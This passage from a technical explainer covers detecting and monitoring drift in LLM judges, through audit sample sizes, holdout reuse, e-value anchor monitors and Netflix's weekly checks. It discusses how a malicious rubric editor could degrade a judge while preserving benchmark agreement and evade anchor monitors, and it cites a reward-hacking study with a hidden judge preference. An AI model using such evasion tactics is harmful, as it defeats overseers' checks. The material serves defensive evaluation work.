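cases. Medical researchers use this formula to compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients, as *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* does for cancer patients in Nairobi. The table applies it to three of the falls that Ding and colleagues measured. They didn't report flip rates, so those in the table are assumptions.

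| Fall in target agreement | Assumed flip rate | Cases to judge | Flips to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.9 points (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 35% | 33 | 12 |
| 9.5 points (Ultra-Real) | 20% | 172 | 34 |
| 2.5 points (Ultra-Creative, after the second benchmark) | 10% | 1,254 | 125 |

The number of cases depends heavily on the flip rate, because repairs and new errors that cancel out add noise. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a plausible range for this rate. At the low end, every flip is a new error, so the flip rate equals the fall. At the high end, the two evaluators' errors are unrelated. For Ultra-Real, the range is 9.5% to 49%, which means the required sample is between 81 and 428 cases. Two versions of the same evaluator usually share many errors, so the true rate is probably well below the top of the range. A team can count the flips before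 it buys any labels, so it doesn't have to guess the rate.

Testing both evaluators on the same cases requires far fewer labels. With a separate random sample for each evaluator, a team would have needed about 425 labelled cases per sample to detect the fall on Ultra-Real. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to size a paired test in G*Power, a free program. The paper favours a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction and would reduce the 172 cases to 135. A one-sided test is reasonable if the team only wants to know whether an edit did harm.

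Detecting large drift therefore takes little labelling. At five minutes a label, one person could label the 34 flips in the second row in under three hours. Small drift takes more, since halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases if the flip rate stays the same, but most teams that train models could collect even 125 labels. However, these numbers apply only to cases from the domain where the drift occurred. A thousand more labels on the benchmark domain would not have revealed any of these falls. The hard part is having labelled cases of the kinds that the edit affected.

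### Random, stratified and flip-focused samples

The simplest plan is to draw target cases at random and label all of them. This gives unbiased estimates of the level of agreement and the change in it, and the team can reuse the labels when it next edits the rubric. Labelling only the flips takes far fewer labels for a single edit, but the next edit will flip different cases. A sensible compromise is to label every flip in a random sample, plus a small random share of the other cases.

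A stratified sample takes a set number of cases from each group, such as each topic or language, so that small groups are not left out. Netflix uses one for the judges that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, divided among those that passed the first time, those that passed after revision and those that the system dropped. The sample favours newer titles, where the researchers expect drift to appear first.

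Whenever some cases are more likely to be chosen than others, the team has to correct for it. Let δ be +1 for a repair, −1 for a new error and 0 for a case that didn't flip. If case i had probability πᵢ of being chosen for labelling, the estimated change in agreement over all N target cases is

$$\widehat{\Delta A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}$$

so that a case with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten cases.

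Without this correction, a harmful edit can look like an improvement. People had failed roughly 54% of the about 900 explanations in Netflix's original benchmark, but bad explanations are far rarer in what the system produces. Kong and colleagues say that agreement on such a set doesn't describe live traffic. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad explanations and passes 95% of good ones, and an edit changes these figures to 86% and 90%. Agreement on the benchmark rises from 86.9% to 87.8%. If only 5% of real explanations are bad, agreement on real traffic falls from 94.3% to 89.8%. This edit would meet the definition of RIPD for any margin below about four points, even though the judge treats each kind of case the same way in both domains and only the mix of cases differs.

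The team may base each case's probability of selection on anything it knows in advance, including the judge's own verdicts. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) analyses a two-stage design in which an LLM rates every case and people rate a subsample. Kim shows that a study needs fewer human ratings if it concentrates them on the types of case where the LLM's ratings predict the human ones poorly.

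The same idea can make a small number of human labels on flips more informative. Suppose an edit causes 2,000 flips and a third judge agrees with the old evaluator on 60% of them. People label a random 100 of the flips and agree with the old evaluator on 70, while the third judge agrees with it on 58 of the same 100. The third judge's rate was 12 points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all the flips is 72%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The correction works even if the third judge is poor, because the labelled subset measures its bias.

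How much the extra judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. With many more judged cases than labelled ones, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by up to 1/(1−ρ²), which is 2 when ρ² is 0.5 and 1.25 when ρ² is 0.2. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests improving the judge or discarding its data when ρ² is below 0.2. It also requires the team to choose the labelled cases at random and tune the judge on other data. If an engineer had adjusted the third judge until it matched the human labels on those 100 flips, the correction would be too small.

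### Drift in a single topic

An edit might lower agreement by 30 points on medical questions, which make up 500 of 10,000 target cases, and leave it unchanged on the rest. Overall agreement would then fall by 1.5 points, which a team could easily mistake for noise. If 40% of medical verdicts and 5% of the others flip, a random sample would need about 2,350 cases to detect the drop, while a sample of only medical questions would need 33.

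A team that labelled 200 medical cases and 200 others, and averaged the results without weighting them, would make the opposite mistake and report a fall of 15 points. The weighted formula gives the correct fall of 1.5 points, but this is of little use to anyone who asks medical questions, so the team should report the change for each group as well as the total.

Checking many groups separately raises the risk of false alarms. If 20 topics are each tested at the 5% level, on average one will appear to have changed even if none has. The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each topic at 0.25%. The medical sample then grows from 33 cases to 63, and all 20 topics together need 1,260 cases, still far fewer than the 2,350 for the random sample. Flip counts can also guide the choice of topics, because they are available before anyone labels a case. In this example, 40% of medical verdicts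 flip.

This helps only if someone has defined the right groups. Kong and colleagues report problems that the judge's agreement scores could have missed. In one, the system compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared surface-level tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met every required criterion but still read as confusing. Nobody had defined categories for these problems in advance, and the raters found them by reading the cases.

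### When the target domain is unknown

A team can label target cases only if it knows what they are. In a DPO run, the target domain is known because it is the file of labelled pairs. People can label a random sample of a couple of hundred pairs from that file before training starts. This is probably the most useful check against the drift that Ding and colleagues produced, and it doesn't require predicting anything about future users.

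Choosing cases is harder in reinforcement learning, because the responses change as the policy improves. The team can label a sample from the first few hundred steps and then more samples as training goes on. A judge used as a filter in a live product has the same problem, since users will ask new kinds of questions. In both cases the labels arrive after the judge is already in use, so they limit the damage from its errors but don't prevent it.

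Before any real cases exist, a team can only assemble a broad set from many sources. That may not help, as Ding and colleagues' second benchmark showed on SafeRLHF-RMB. Even a random sample from the right domain can miss a rare topic. If a topic makes up 1% of the target, a sample of 172 cases has an 18% chance of containing none on that topic, and on average contains fewer than two cases on that topic. A team that worries about a particular rare harm has to seek out cases of it.

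### When people disagree about the answer

So far, each case has had one correct verdict. But for the bread question, "Dead yeast." and the longer answer are both defensible, and reasonable people will choose differently. For such cases, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, from a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable option.

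Forced choices lose information. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B:

| | Only A is acceptable | Either is acceptable | Only B is acceptable | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People hold opposing views | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 for A, 60 for B |
| Most people don't mind | 0 | 80 | 20 | 40 for A, 60 for B |

In the second row, the people who don't mind are split evenly. A judge that picks A contradicts 60 people in the first row and only 20 in the second, even though the forced choices are the same in both rows. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no calculation can recover the response sets from forced choices in such a task, even if raters never make mistakes. Adding an option such as "either" or "maybe" removes the problem if raters use it consistently.

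In a case study of toxic comments, researchers compared five commercial models as judges by how often each would make the same decision as human raters to allow or suppress a comment. The data didn't record every label a rater would have accepted, so the researchers varied an assumption about how often raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would still have accepted it. When they assumed 30%, choosing by the usual agreement score led to Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made the same decision as people on 55% of comments. Mistral Small did so on 84%, which gives Sonnet a relative shortfall of 34%, as the paper's abstract reports. When they assumed 20% or less, Sonnet was the best choice. The case study shows how far a standard validation could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

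Annotators labelling cases for a drift check should be able to mark both responses as acceptable. When the judge's verdict flips on such a case, the flip neither fixes an error nor adds one, so it is left out of the paired test. These flips should still be counted separately, because the policy also trains on the judge's verdicts in these cases and can learn any preference they contain.

Annotators also make plain mistakes, which make drift look smaller than it is. If a fraction e of labels are wrong at random, the measured fall is the true fall times (1−2e). With 20% of labels wrong, a true fall of 9.5 points is measured as 5.7, and the required sample in the earlier table grows from 172 cases to 481, with 96 flips to label. Flips tend to be close calls, so a 20% error rate is plausible.

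A team might try to reduce labelling errors by having three people label each case and taking the majority label. If their errors are independent, this cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, but it triples the number of labels per case. For detecting an average change, it is better to label more cases once each, which requires roughly 40% fewer labels in total. Several labels per case are more useful for decisions about individual cases. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a single rating per item led to a different allow-or-suppress decision from the full population of raters on 30% of items, and moving from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. Neither plan helps if most annotators share a bias, such as a habit of favouring longer answers, because the extra labels will contain the same bias.

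Netflix bases a judge's pass mark on how much its human raters disagree. At least three people rate each explanation, and their majority verdict is the reference. The judge passes if its score against that reference is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The pass mark therefore falls when raters disagree about a difficult sample, which is fair to the judge but could hide drift in the cases that people find hardest. The comparison favours the raters, because each of them helps to form the majority. If three raters and the judge are each right 80% of the time, independently, each rater will match the majority on 84% of cases, while the judge will match it on about 74%. A standard deviation calculated from three people is also very imprecise, so the pass mark will vary a good deal from one sample to the next.

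### Keeping audit cases from the editor

A set of labelled cases becomes less informative each time someone uses its results to revise the rubric. Suppose an engineer tries 50 rewrites, each of which flips 10% of verdicts and truly lowers agreement by 5 points. On 200 audit cases, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 50 will look as good as the original, and even an honest engineer may adopt a harmful rubric.

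In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with simulated data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 attributes and a label assigned by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels more than half the time. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data, although the analyst had used the holdout cases only to check attributes one at a time, not for training.

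Their remedy is Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst chooses a quantity to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two results are within a small, slightly randomised threshold of each other, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the holdout figure is close to it. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning results. In the same experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting and reported an accuracy close to the true 50%.

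Dwork and colleagues prove that the holdout set can safely be used to answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with its size, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the constants are far too large for human-labelled data. Their theorem requires about 5.5 million holdout cases to answer 100 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence, even if only one question is allowed to reveal overfitting. They say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones. The result can still guide practice with a few hundred audit cases, but it doesn't guarantee accurate answers at that size.

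A second method in the same work, SparseValidate, suits small sets better. It answers each question with only yes or no, and its guarantee comes from counting the sequences of answers the analyst could have seen. Suppose a harmful rubric has a 1% chance of passing a fresh audit set. An editor is told only "pass" or "fail", revises after each failure, and stops at the first pass. An editor who reaches the tenth attempt must have seen nine failures, so only one sequence is possible by then. The chance that a harmful rubric passes within ten attempts is therefore at most 10%. If the editor saw exact scores on 200 cases instead, there would be 201⁹ possible sequences, too many for this argument to give any guarantee.

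This suggests some rules for a drift audit. Someone other than the rubric's editor should hold the cases and run the test. The editor should have separate labelled cases and learn only whether the rubric passed. The team should log every attempt and replace the set after a fixed number of attempts. Netflix uses a form of rotation, testing the judge on each week's newly rated explanations and then adding them to the data for tuning it. Monitoring over time also raises the chance of a false alarm, because it checks the same evaluator repeatedly.

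Keeping the target labels secret matters even more if someone editing the rubric means harm. Ding and colleagues' search did far less damage without labelled target cases to guide it, so sharing those labels with everyone who edits the rubric would help a malicious editor do more damage.

But keeping cases secret does not help if they come from the wrong domain. Dwork and colleagues' guarantees apply only when the holdout cases come from the same domain as the cases of interest. Ding and colleagues' edited rubrics passed on benchmark cases that the search had never used, so they would have passed even if the benchmark had been completely secret. With a secret set of about 170 cases from the target domain, Ding and colleagues would probably have detected the fall on Ultra-Real.

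That last estimate comes from arithmetic, not a trial. Ding and colleagues did not test a hidden or rotating set of target cases as a remedy, and Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst in a setting unrelated to LLM judges. Neither experiment shows how well such a set would work against an editor who knows it exists, can submit many rubrics, and has some idea of what the hidden cases are like.

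## Monitoring a judge over time

A labelled audit shows whether a judge had drifted by the day of the audit. The provider may replace the model at any time afterwards, so a team has to repeat the check for as long as it uses the judge. Repeating the check raises the overall chance of a false alarm, because a test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single run.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

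Suppose a team labels a fresh sample every week and tests at the 5% level whether agreement has fallen. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

A dashboard may instead rerun the test whenever a result arrives, using all the data so far. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly. It still keeps growing, because the average fluctuates as results come in and crossing the threshold once is enough to trigger an alarm. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies comparing two groups with no real difference and tested each study 100 times as the data arrived. At least one test was significant in 37.6% of the studies. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports the same problem in simulated surveys with a test after every ten respondents.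 According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the false-alarm rate can reach 100% if the sample may grow without limit, as it may for a judge monitor with no planned end.

A team that can fix the number of checks in advance can use a group-sequential design, which sets a stricter threshold for each check than a single test would need. For open-ended monitoring, the team can use e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and averages at most one when the null hypothesis (here, that the judge hasn't changed) is true.

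An e-value can be thought of as the payout of a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly that the judge has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by an e-value. If the judge hasn't changed, the money doesn't grow on average, however the gambler bets and whenever they stop. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change, and the team can check for one after every result. In Patra and Jha's simulation, a procedure of this type raised false alarms in 2.2% of studies over the same 100 looks.

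### The anchor method

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this betting method to an LLM judge that continuously scores a product's responses. When the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. The same ambiguity arises in training, where the judge scores a policy's responses instead of a product's.

Before monitoring starts, the team chooses an anchor set, a fixed group of cases with human scores that don't change. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth incoming item, a program picks one of these cases at random and has the current judge score it again. The product's new responses never enter the anchor set, so a decline in the product's quality can't affect these scores.

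For each criterion, let y be the judge's new score for the anchor and h the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The method rescales the gap between them so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the human gave the same score. The baseline q₀ is the average of g over the whole anchor set, computed from the original judge's scores. A judge can be stricter than people from the start without causing an alarm, because only a departure from the baseline triggers one.

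To look for a harsher judge, each re-scoring i multiplies the wealth W by an e-value:

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i), \qquad W_n = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_n$$

λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q₀ and the e-value averages 1, so the bet is fair. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to fall below q₀ and wealth tends to grow. A second process with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient judge.

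The program has to set λ before it receives the new score, or the bet would not be fair. It also caps λ at 1/(1−q₀) so that wealth cannot become negative. Li sets λ by dividing the average of the earlier differences q₀ − g by the average of their squares. The bet is therefore large when earlier anchor scores were consistently on one side of the baseline and small when they were scattered around it.

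### A run by hand

Take one criterion, helpfulness, and suppose the original judge matched people on average, so that q₀ is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the bet at 1.6. The judge has become stricter, and the program re-scores five anchors:

| Anchor | Human score | New judge score | g | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
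| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 1.20 | 1.61 |

The new scores are 0.15 lower than the human ones on average, and wealth has grown by 61%. At that pace, it would reach 100 after about 48 re-scorings, or 240 incoming items. If the judge had not changed, gaps of −0.25 and +0.25 would be equally common. One gap of each kind multiplies wealth by 1.20 × 0.80 = 0.96, so wealth would usually shrink.

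The alarm threshold follows from the fairness of the bet. If 1,000 monitors of an unchanged judge each start with a wealth of 1 and stop if it reaches 100, their total wealth stays at 1,000 on average, so on average at most ten of them reach 100. This is an example of Ville's inequality, which states that the chance of wealth *ever* reaching a level c is at most 1/c.

Monitoring R criteria in two directions takes 2R processes, each of which could raise a false alarm. To keep the total risk of a false alarm below α, the method raises an alarm when any process reaches 2R/α. For five criteria and a risk of 10%, the threshold is 100.

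### Blaming the judge or the product

A separate monitor tracks the product's quality. In Li's system, a cheap judge scores every item and the main judge scores a sample. The program combines these scores into a wealth process for each pair of topic and criterion, which is designed to detect only falls in quality. If the main judge becomes harsher, its scores fall, and the monitor may raise an alarm even though the product has not changed.

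The method uses a guard window, measured in incoming items, to determine whether the judge or the product has changed. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor does, or within the guard window after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. If the window passes without an anchor alarm, the method attributes the change to the product. Suppose the judge has drifted, and the product monitor raises an alarm at item 600 and the anchor monitor at item 735. A window of 50 items wrongly attributes the change to the product, while a window of 300 correctly attributes it to the judge. However, a wider window also delays the response to a real decline in the product.

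When both alarms occur within the window, the method attributes them to the judge, even if the product has also declined, because the product monitor is unreliable when its judge has changed. The team has to fix or replace the judge and then measure the product again.

Li proves that when only the product has changed, the method attributes the change to the judge with probability at most α. There is no such limit on the opposite error, attributing a change in the judge to the product. Whether that error occurs depends on which monitor raises its alarm first. Li claims in the conclusion that the method guarantees against this error too, but the paper's proofs and experiments don't support that.

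### What the experiments found

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant responses that people rated on five criteria, and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) that people rated on four criteria. The main judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li scored about 1,500 items from each dataset in advance and used the stored scores to build simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change at item 300. Each condition had 60 runs with different random draws. Unless stated otherwise, there were 200 anchors, with one anchor re-scored for every five items in the stream.

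The judge changed in two realistic ways. The first change replaced the original model with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The second kept the same model but added a stricter prompt with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. For the stricter prompt, the table combines 60 runs in which only the judge changed with 60 in which the product also got worse.

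| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New model detected, 50 anchors, one re-scoring per 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge, guard window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms with no change, anchor method | 3% | 3% |
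| False alarms with no change, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

After every re-scoring, the rolling z-test compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level. Li calls it the industry default. On HelpSteer2, it raised as many false alarms as 27 independent tests would. The anchor method raised far fewer, even though its nominal limit was looser, at 10%.

The anchor method is slower, though. Its median delay in detecting the new model was 498 items on HelpSteer2, compared with 130 for the z-test. Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, was a fairer comparison. Li calibrated it on 60 extra streams to limit its false alarms, and it detected the new model in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs. Li did not test a group-sequential design.

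The result of 60 out of 60 is probably slightly too high, because another of Li's results tables puts detection at 97%, or 58 runs. That table probably leaves out two alarms that came before the judge changed, since excluding early alarms also explains its detection rate for the z-test. The new model, which Li describes as a silent version update, is a smaller model from a different product line. A routine update might move the scores less and take longer to detect.

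The new model was never mistaken for a decline in the product, partly because, as Li acknowledges, the product monitor checks only for declines and the new model was more lenient. The stricter prompt is therefore the better test of attribution. Of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2, 53 came from runs in which the product had also declined, so those verdicts identified only one of the two changes.

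### Too few anchors

Li made the judge artificially harsher by 0.25 and used a guard window of 50 items. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the judge had changed, and in 58 of the 60 on TL;DR. The harsher scores triggered the product monitor's alarm about 300 items before the anchor monitor could raise its own. With the larger anchor budget, the method made this error in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and five of the TL;DR runs.

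The re-scoring rate probably matters more than the number of anchors. Over the 900 items after the change, re-scoring one anchor every 20 items provides 45 results, while re-scoring one every five provides 180. A larger anchor set makes the anchors more representative of the cases the judge handles. Li argues that it also speeds up the alarm, but the program re-scores one anchor at a time whatever the size of the set.

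A stronger product monitor makes the problem worse because it reacts faster to the changed judge. On HelpSteer2, with the stricter prompt and the short window, the share of runs that wrongly attributed the change to the product rose from 3% with Li's cheapest product monitor to 33% with the most powerful one. A team that improves its product monitor therefore has to re-score anchors more often or widen the window.

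At Li's price of $0.00156 per call, one re-scoring for every five preference labels would add only about $6 to the cost of 20,000 labels. The human labels are the main expense, but the team pays for them only once.

### What an alarm means

Each anchor's frozen human score enters both the current gap and the baseline, so the human scores cancel on average. Wealth grows when the judge's average score on the anchors changes. An alarm therefore shows that the judge's scoring has changed, but not that it has moved away from human scores. The team has to compare the old and new gaps to find that out. If the judge used to score 0.10 below people and now scores 0.03 below them, the change may be an improvement.

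The average can also hide changes to individual scores. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge on HelpSteer2, 30% of the correctness scores changed, but their average moved by only 0.008. The method detected the new model through other criteria, and would probably have missed it if correctness had been the only one.

The experiments have other limits. Li worked alone and used Gemini models for every judge. Li also simulated the streams from stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Real judges vary from run to run, so a baseline from a single pass would contain a small error, and a monitor that ran long enough would eventually report that error as drift. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

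The change also came at item 300 every time, after about 60 re-scorings. A judge that changed after a year would be harder to catch, because the average that sets the bet would come mostly from results before the change. And the monitor combines all topics, so a change confined to questions about code would barely move its average.

Finally, nobody designed these changes to evade detection. Someone who knew the anchors could search for a rubric that left the judge's anchor scores unchanged, much as Ding and colleagues searched for rubrics that maintained benchmark agreement.

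### Applying anchors to rubric-induced drift

A team would naturally take its anchors from the benchmark domain, where it already has human labels. Such anchors can fail by construction against RIPD. For preference labels, the natural statistic is agreement, so let g be 1 when the judge's verdict on an anchor matches the human label and 0 when it doesn't. Under the most damaging of Ding and colleagues' rubrics, benchmark agreement rose from 0.686 to 0.706. A process that bets on a fall would multiply its wealth by 1 − 0.02λ on average, so its wealth would tend to shrink however long it ran. A process that bets on a rise would need more than 3,000 re-scorings to raise an alarm, and the alarm would seem to show that the judge had improved.

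Anchors from the target domain would work much better. Suppose agreement falls from q to p. The best possible bet multiplies wealth by p/q after a match and by (1−p)/(1−q) after a mismatch. The logarithm of wealth then grows with each re-scoring by an average of

$$D = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With one process and a false-alarm risk of 5%, the threshold is 20, and wealth reaches it after about ln(20)/D re-scorings:

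| Target agreement | Multiplier after a match | Multiplier after a mismatch | D | Re-scorings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.619 → 0.524 (Ultra-Real) | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.019 | about 160 |
| 0.826 → 0.547 (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 0.66 | 2.60 | 0.208 | about 15 |

With one re-scoring for every five labels, 160 re-scorings correspond to 800 labels. Ding and colleagues trained on 20,000 labelled pairs from each domain, so a team could stop labelling after 4% of one domain's labels, before training on any of them.

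These numbers come from arithmetic, not an experiment, and they are optimistic because the best bet requires knowing in advance how far agreement will fall. A team could instead divide its starting money equally among four bets of different sizes. If one of them happened to be the best bet, it alone would reach the threshold after about 235 re-scorings on Ultra-Real and 21 on SafeRLHF-RMB.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor starts when the rubric changes. On Ultra-Real, the ideal bet loses almost as fast before the change as it gains afterwards, so 1,000 re-scorings before the change would add nearly 1,000 to the delay. Starting a new process every week avoids this. For a total false-alarm risk of 5% a year, each of the 52 processes would need a threshold of 1,040. The required re-scorings would rise to about 370 and 34, and the team would have to complete them within one week.

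A fixed set of anchors can also misrepresent its domain. If 20% of verdicts flip and true agreement across the domain falls by 9.5 points, the fall on 200 anchors will typically differ from the true fall by about three points. Re-scoring the same anchors more often measures the fall on those anchors more precisely, but provides no more information about other cases.

When a team edits its own rubric, it knows when the change happened and doesn't need a sequential method to detect it. Before adopting the edit, the team can have the new evaluator judge every labelled target case. At Li's prices, 200 cases would cost about 31 cents. Continuous re-scoring is for unannounced changes, such as a new model behind the API or an unreviewed edit. To catch these, the anchors have to pass through the same prompt template and parser as the real cases.

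The average reward is supposed to rise during reinforcement learning, so growing leniency in the judge can be mistaken for improvement in the model. Li's product monitor ignores rises, and a team would have to rely on the anchors to find out why the reward was going up.

### Fresh cases

Frozen anchors can't reveal a change in the incoming cases, because they don't include any. A team needs fresh human labels for that, and the combination of the two narrows down the cause:

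| What changed | Frozen anchors | Fresh human-labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, rubric or parser, for the worse | Agreement falls if the anchors include the affected kinds of case | Agreement falls |
| Incoming cases became harder to judge | No change | Agreement falls |
| People's standards moved | No change | Agreement falls |
| Responses got worse, and the judge scores them correctly | No change | Agreement holds while scores fall |

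The second and third rows look the same, but the team can tell them apart by asking people to relabel some of the old anchors. If the new labels differ from the frozen ones, the standard has probably changed, and the anchors need replacing. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically for this reason.

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind of drift in the second row. It treats judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement when the cases change, and its system responds by rewriting the judge's prompt. The experiments used 600 German and English e-commerce conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. Each run was a stream of 500 conversation turns. In the drift experiments, the mix of high- and low-scoring turns changed abruptly after turn 214. By default, the system tried to improve the prompt at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

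The rewritten prompts worked well on the old cases but poorly on those that came after the shift. In one setup, which rewrote only the rubric for GPT-5.4-nano, the judge's average error was 54% lower than with the original prompt just before the shift and 8% higher right after it. The error was still 4% higher after the next rewrite, and was 32% lower only after the last one. These are medians for streams that began with low scores. A setup that rewrote the instructions and then added selected examples kept more of its advantage, with an error 21% below the original prompt's right after the shift.

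Kleinkop and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 ratings reached a set level. For the rubric-only method, the most sensitive version rewrote the prompt when the average error over 20 ratings reached 0.4, and its overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the fixed schedule. Because 0.4 is below that version's own overall error, it must have rewritten the prompt often, with up to 25 attempts instead of six. The gain may therefore come from more frequent tuning and not from better timing.

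This trigger has the same flaw as the rolling z-test, because it repeatedly compares a noisy average with a fixed level. If the rewrite is harmless, a false alarm wastes only some computing. But every rewrite carries the same risks as any other rubric edit, so a team that automates rewriting has to check each new prompt on labelled cases that were not used for tuning.

In the experiment, the system also received a human score immediately after every turn. Kleinkop and colleagues say that real feedback is sparser and noisier, and arrives later. Their results cover one dataset, with three random streams for each condition.

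### A weekly routine in production

At Netflix, Kong and colleagues run a slower version of this loop on a weekly sample of about 300 human-rated explanations. They measure how often a judge rejects bad explanations, how often it passes good ones, and how often it rejects a bad one for the same reason as the raters. They get an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any of these measures. They apply the same threshold separately to newly added titles.

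An alert starts an automatic revision of the rubric. A person must approve the new version before it is used, and the team keeps the old one in case they need to restore it. No alert occurred during a five-week test with tens of millions of members, so this revision process has never run in production.

Five weeks without an alert is weak evidence that the judges were stable. Netflix has three judges, and if the team checked each on three measures in both samples, it made 90 comparisons. If each comparison had a 5% false-alarm rate and the results were independent, the chance of no alert would be about 1%. The results are certainly not independent, but the two-standard-deviation threshold probably triggers far fewer alerts than a 5% test would, which avoids constant false alarms but makes moderate drift easier to miss.

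A sustained drop in the share of first drafts that pass could come from a problem with the model that writes the explanations or from a judge that has become stricter. As a rule of thumb, Kong and colleagues attribute the drop to the writing model and not to judge drift. The weekly human labels can separate the two causes, because a stricter judge would start to reject explanations that people accept.

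When reviewers keep finding a problem that the measures miss, the team revises the guidelines. The raters' instructions and the judges' rubrics are both based on the guidelines, so a revision changes both. Agreement between raters and judges then reflects a different standard than it did before the revision, and a team that also kept frozen anchors would have to relabel them.

Going back to the old rubric helps only if the rubric caused the problem. If the provider has replaced the model, the old rubric will run on the new one, and its earlier validation no longer applies. If the catalogue has changed, the old rubric may do worse than the new one. Where the verdicts serve as training labels, the team also has to deal with the labels the judge produced before the alarm. In Li's HelpSteer2 runs with the new model, half the alarms came more than 498 items after the change. An alarm doesn't show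 when the change happened, but the team can look for the date in its records, or have a trusted evaluator rejudge the recent pairs to find where the verdicts begin to differ.

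## Looking for drift in the trained model

A policy may already have trained on the judge's recent labels by the time a monitor raises an alarm. The team then has to find out whether the policy's behaviour changed and whether the labels caused the change. The cause is harder to establish, because a new policy usually differs from the previous one in its data, settings and starting model as well as its labels.

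### The need for a second policy

The cleanest test is to train two policies from the same starting weights on the same response pairs, one with the old evaluator's labels and the other with the new evaluator's. The training data differ only in the labels that flipped, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from them. Ding and colleagues used this design to connect their edited rubrics to worse policies.

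Few teams can do this with a production model, because a second full training run is expensive and the old evaluator may no longer exist. For DPO, the old evaluator's labels are enough if the team stored them with the response pairs. Reinforcement learning requires the old evaluator itself, because each policy generates new responses that must be scored during training.

Without a second policy for comparison, a team can miss the harm done by a flawed judge because the model may still improve. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a judge with a hidden preference for certain words to train a small model to answer health questions. The model's score on HealthBench, which tests such answers, rose from 42.8 to 44.4. Comparing the model before and after training would have shown only this gain, but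 the same training without the hidden preference raised the score to 47.4.

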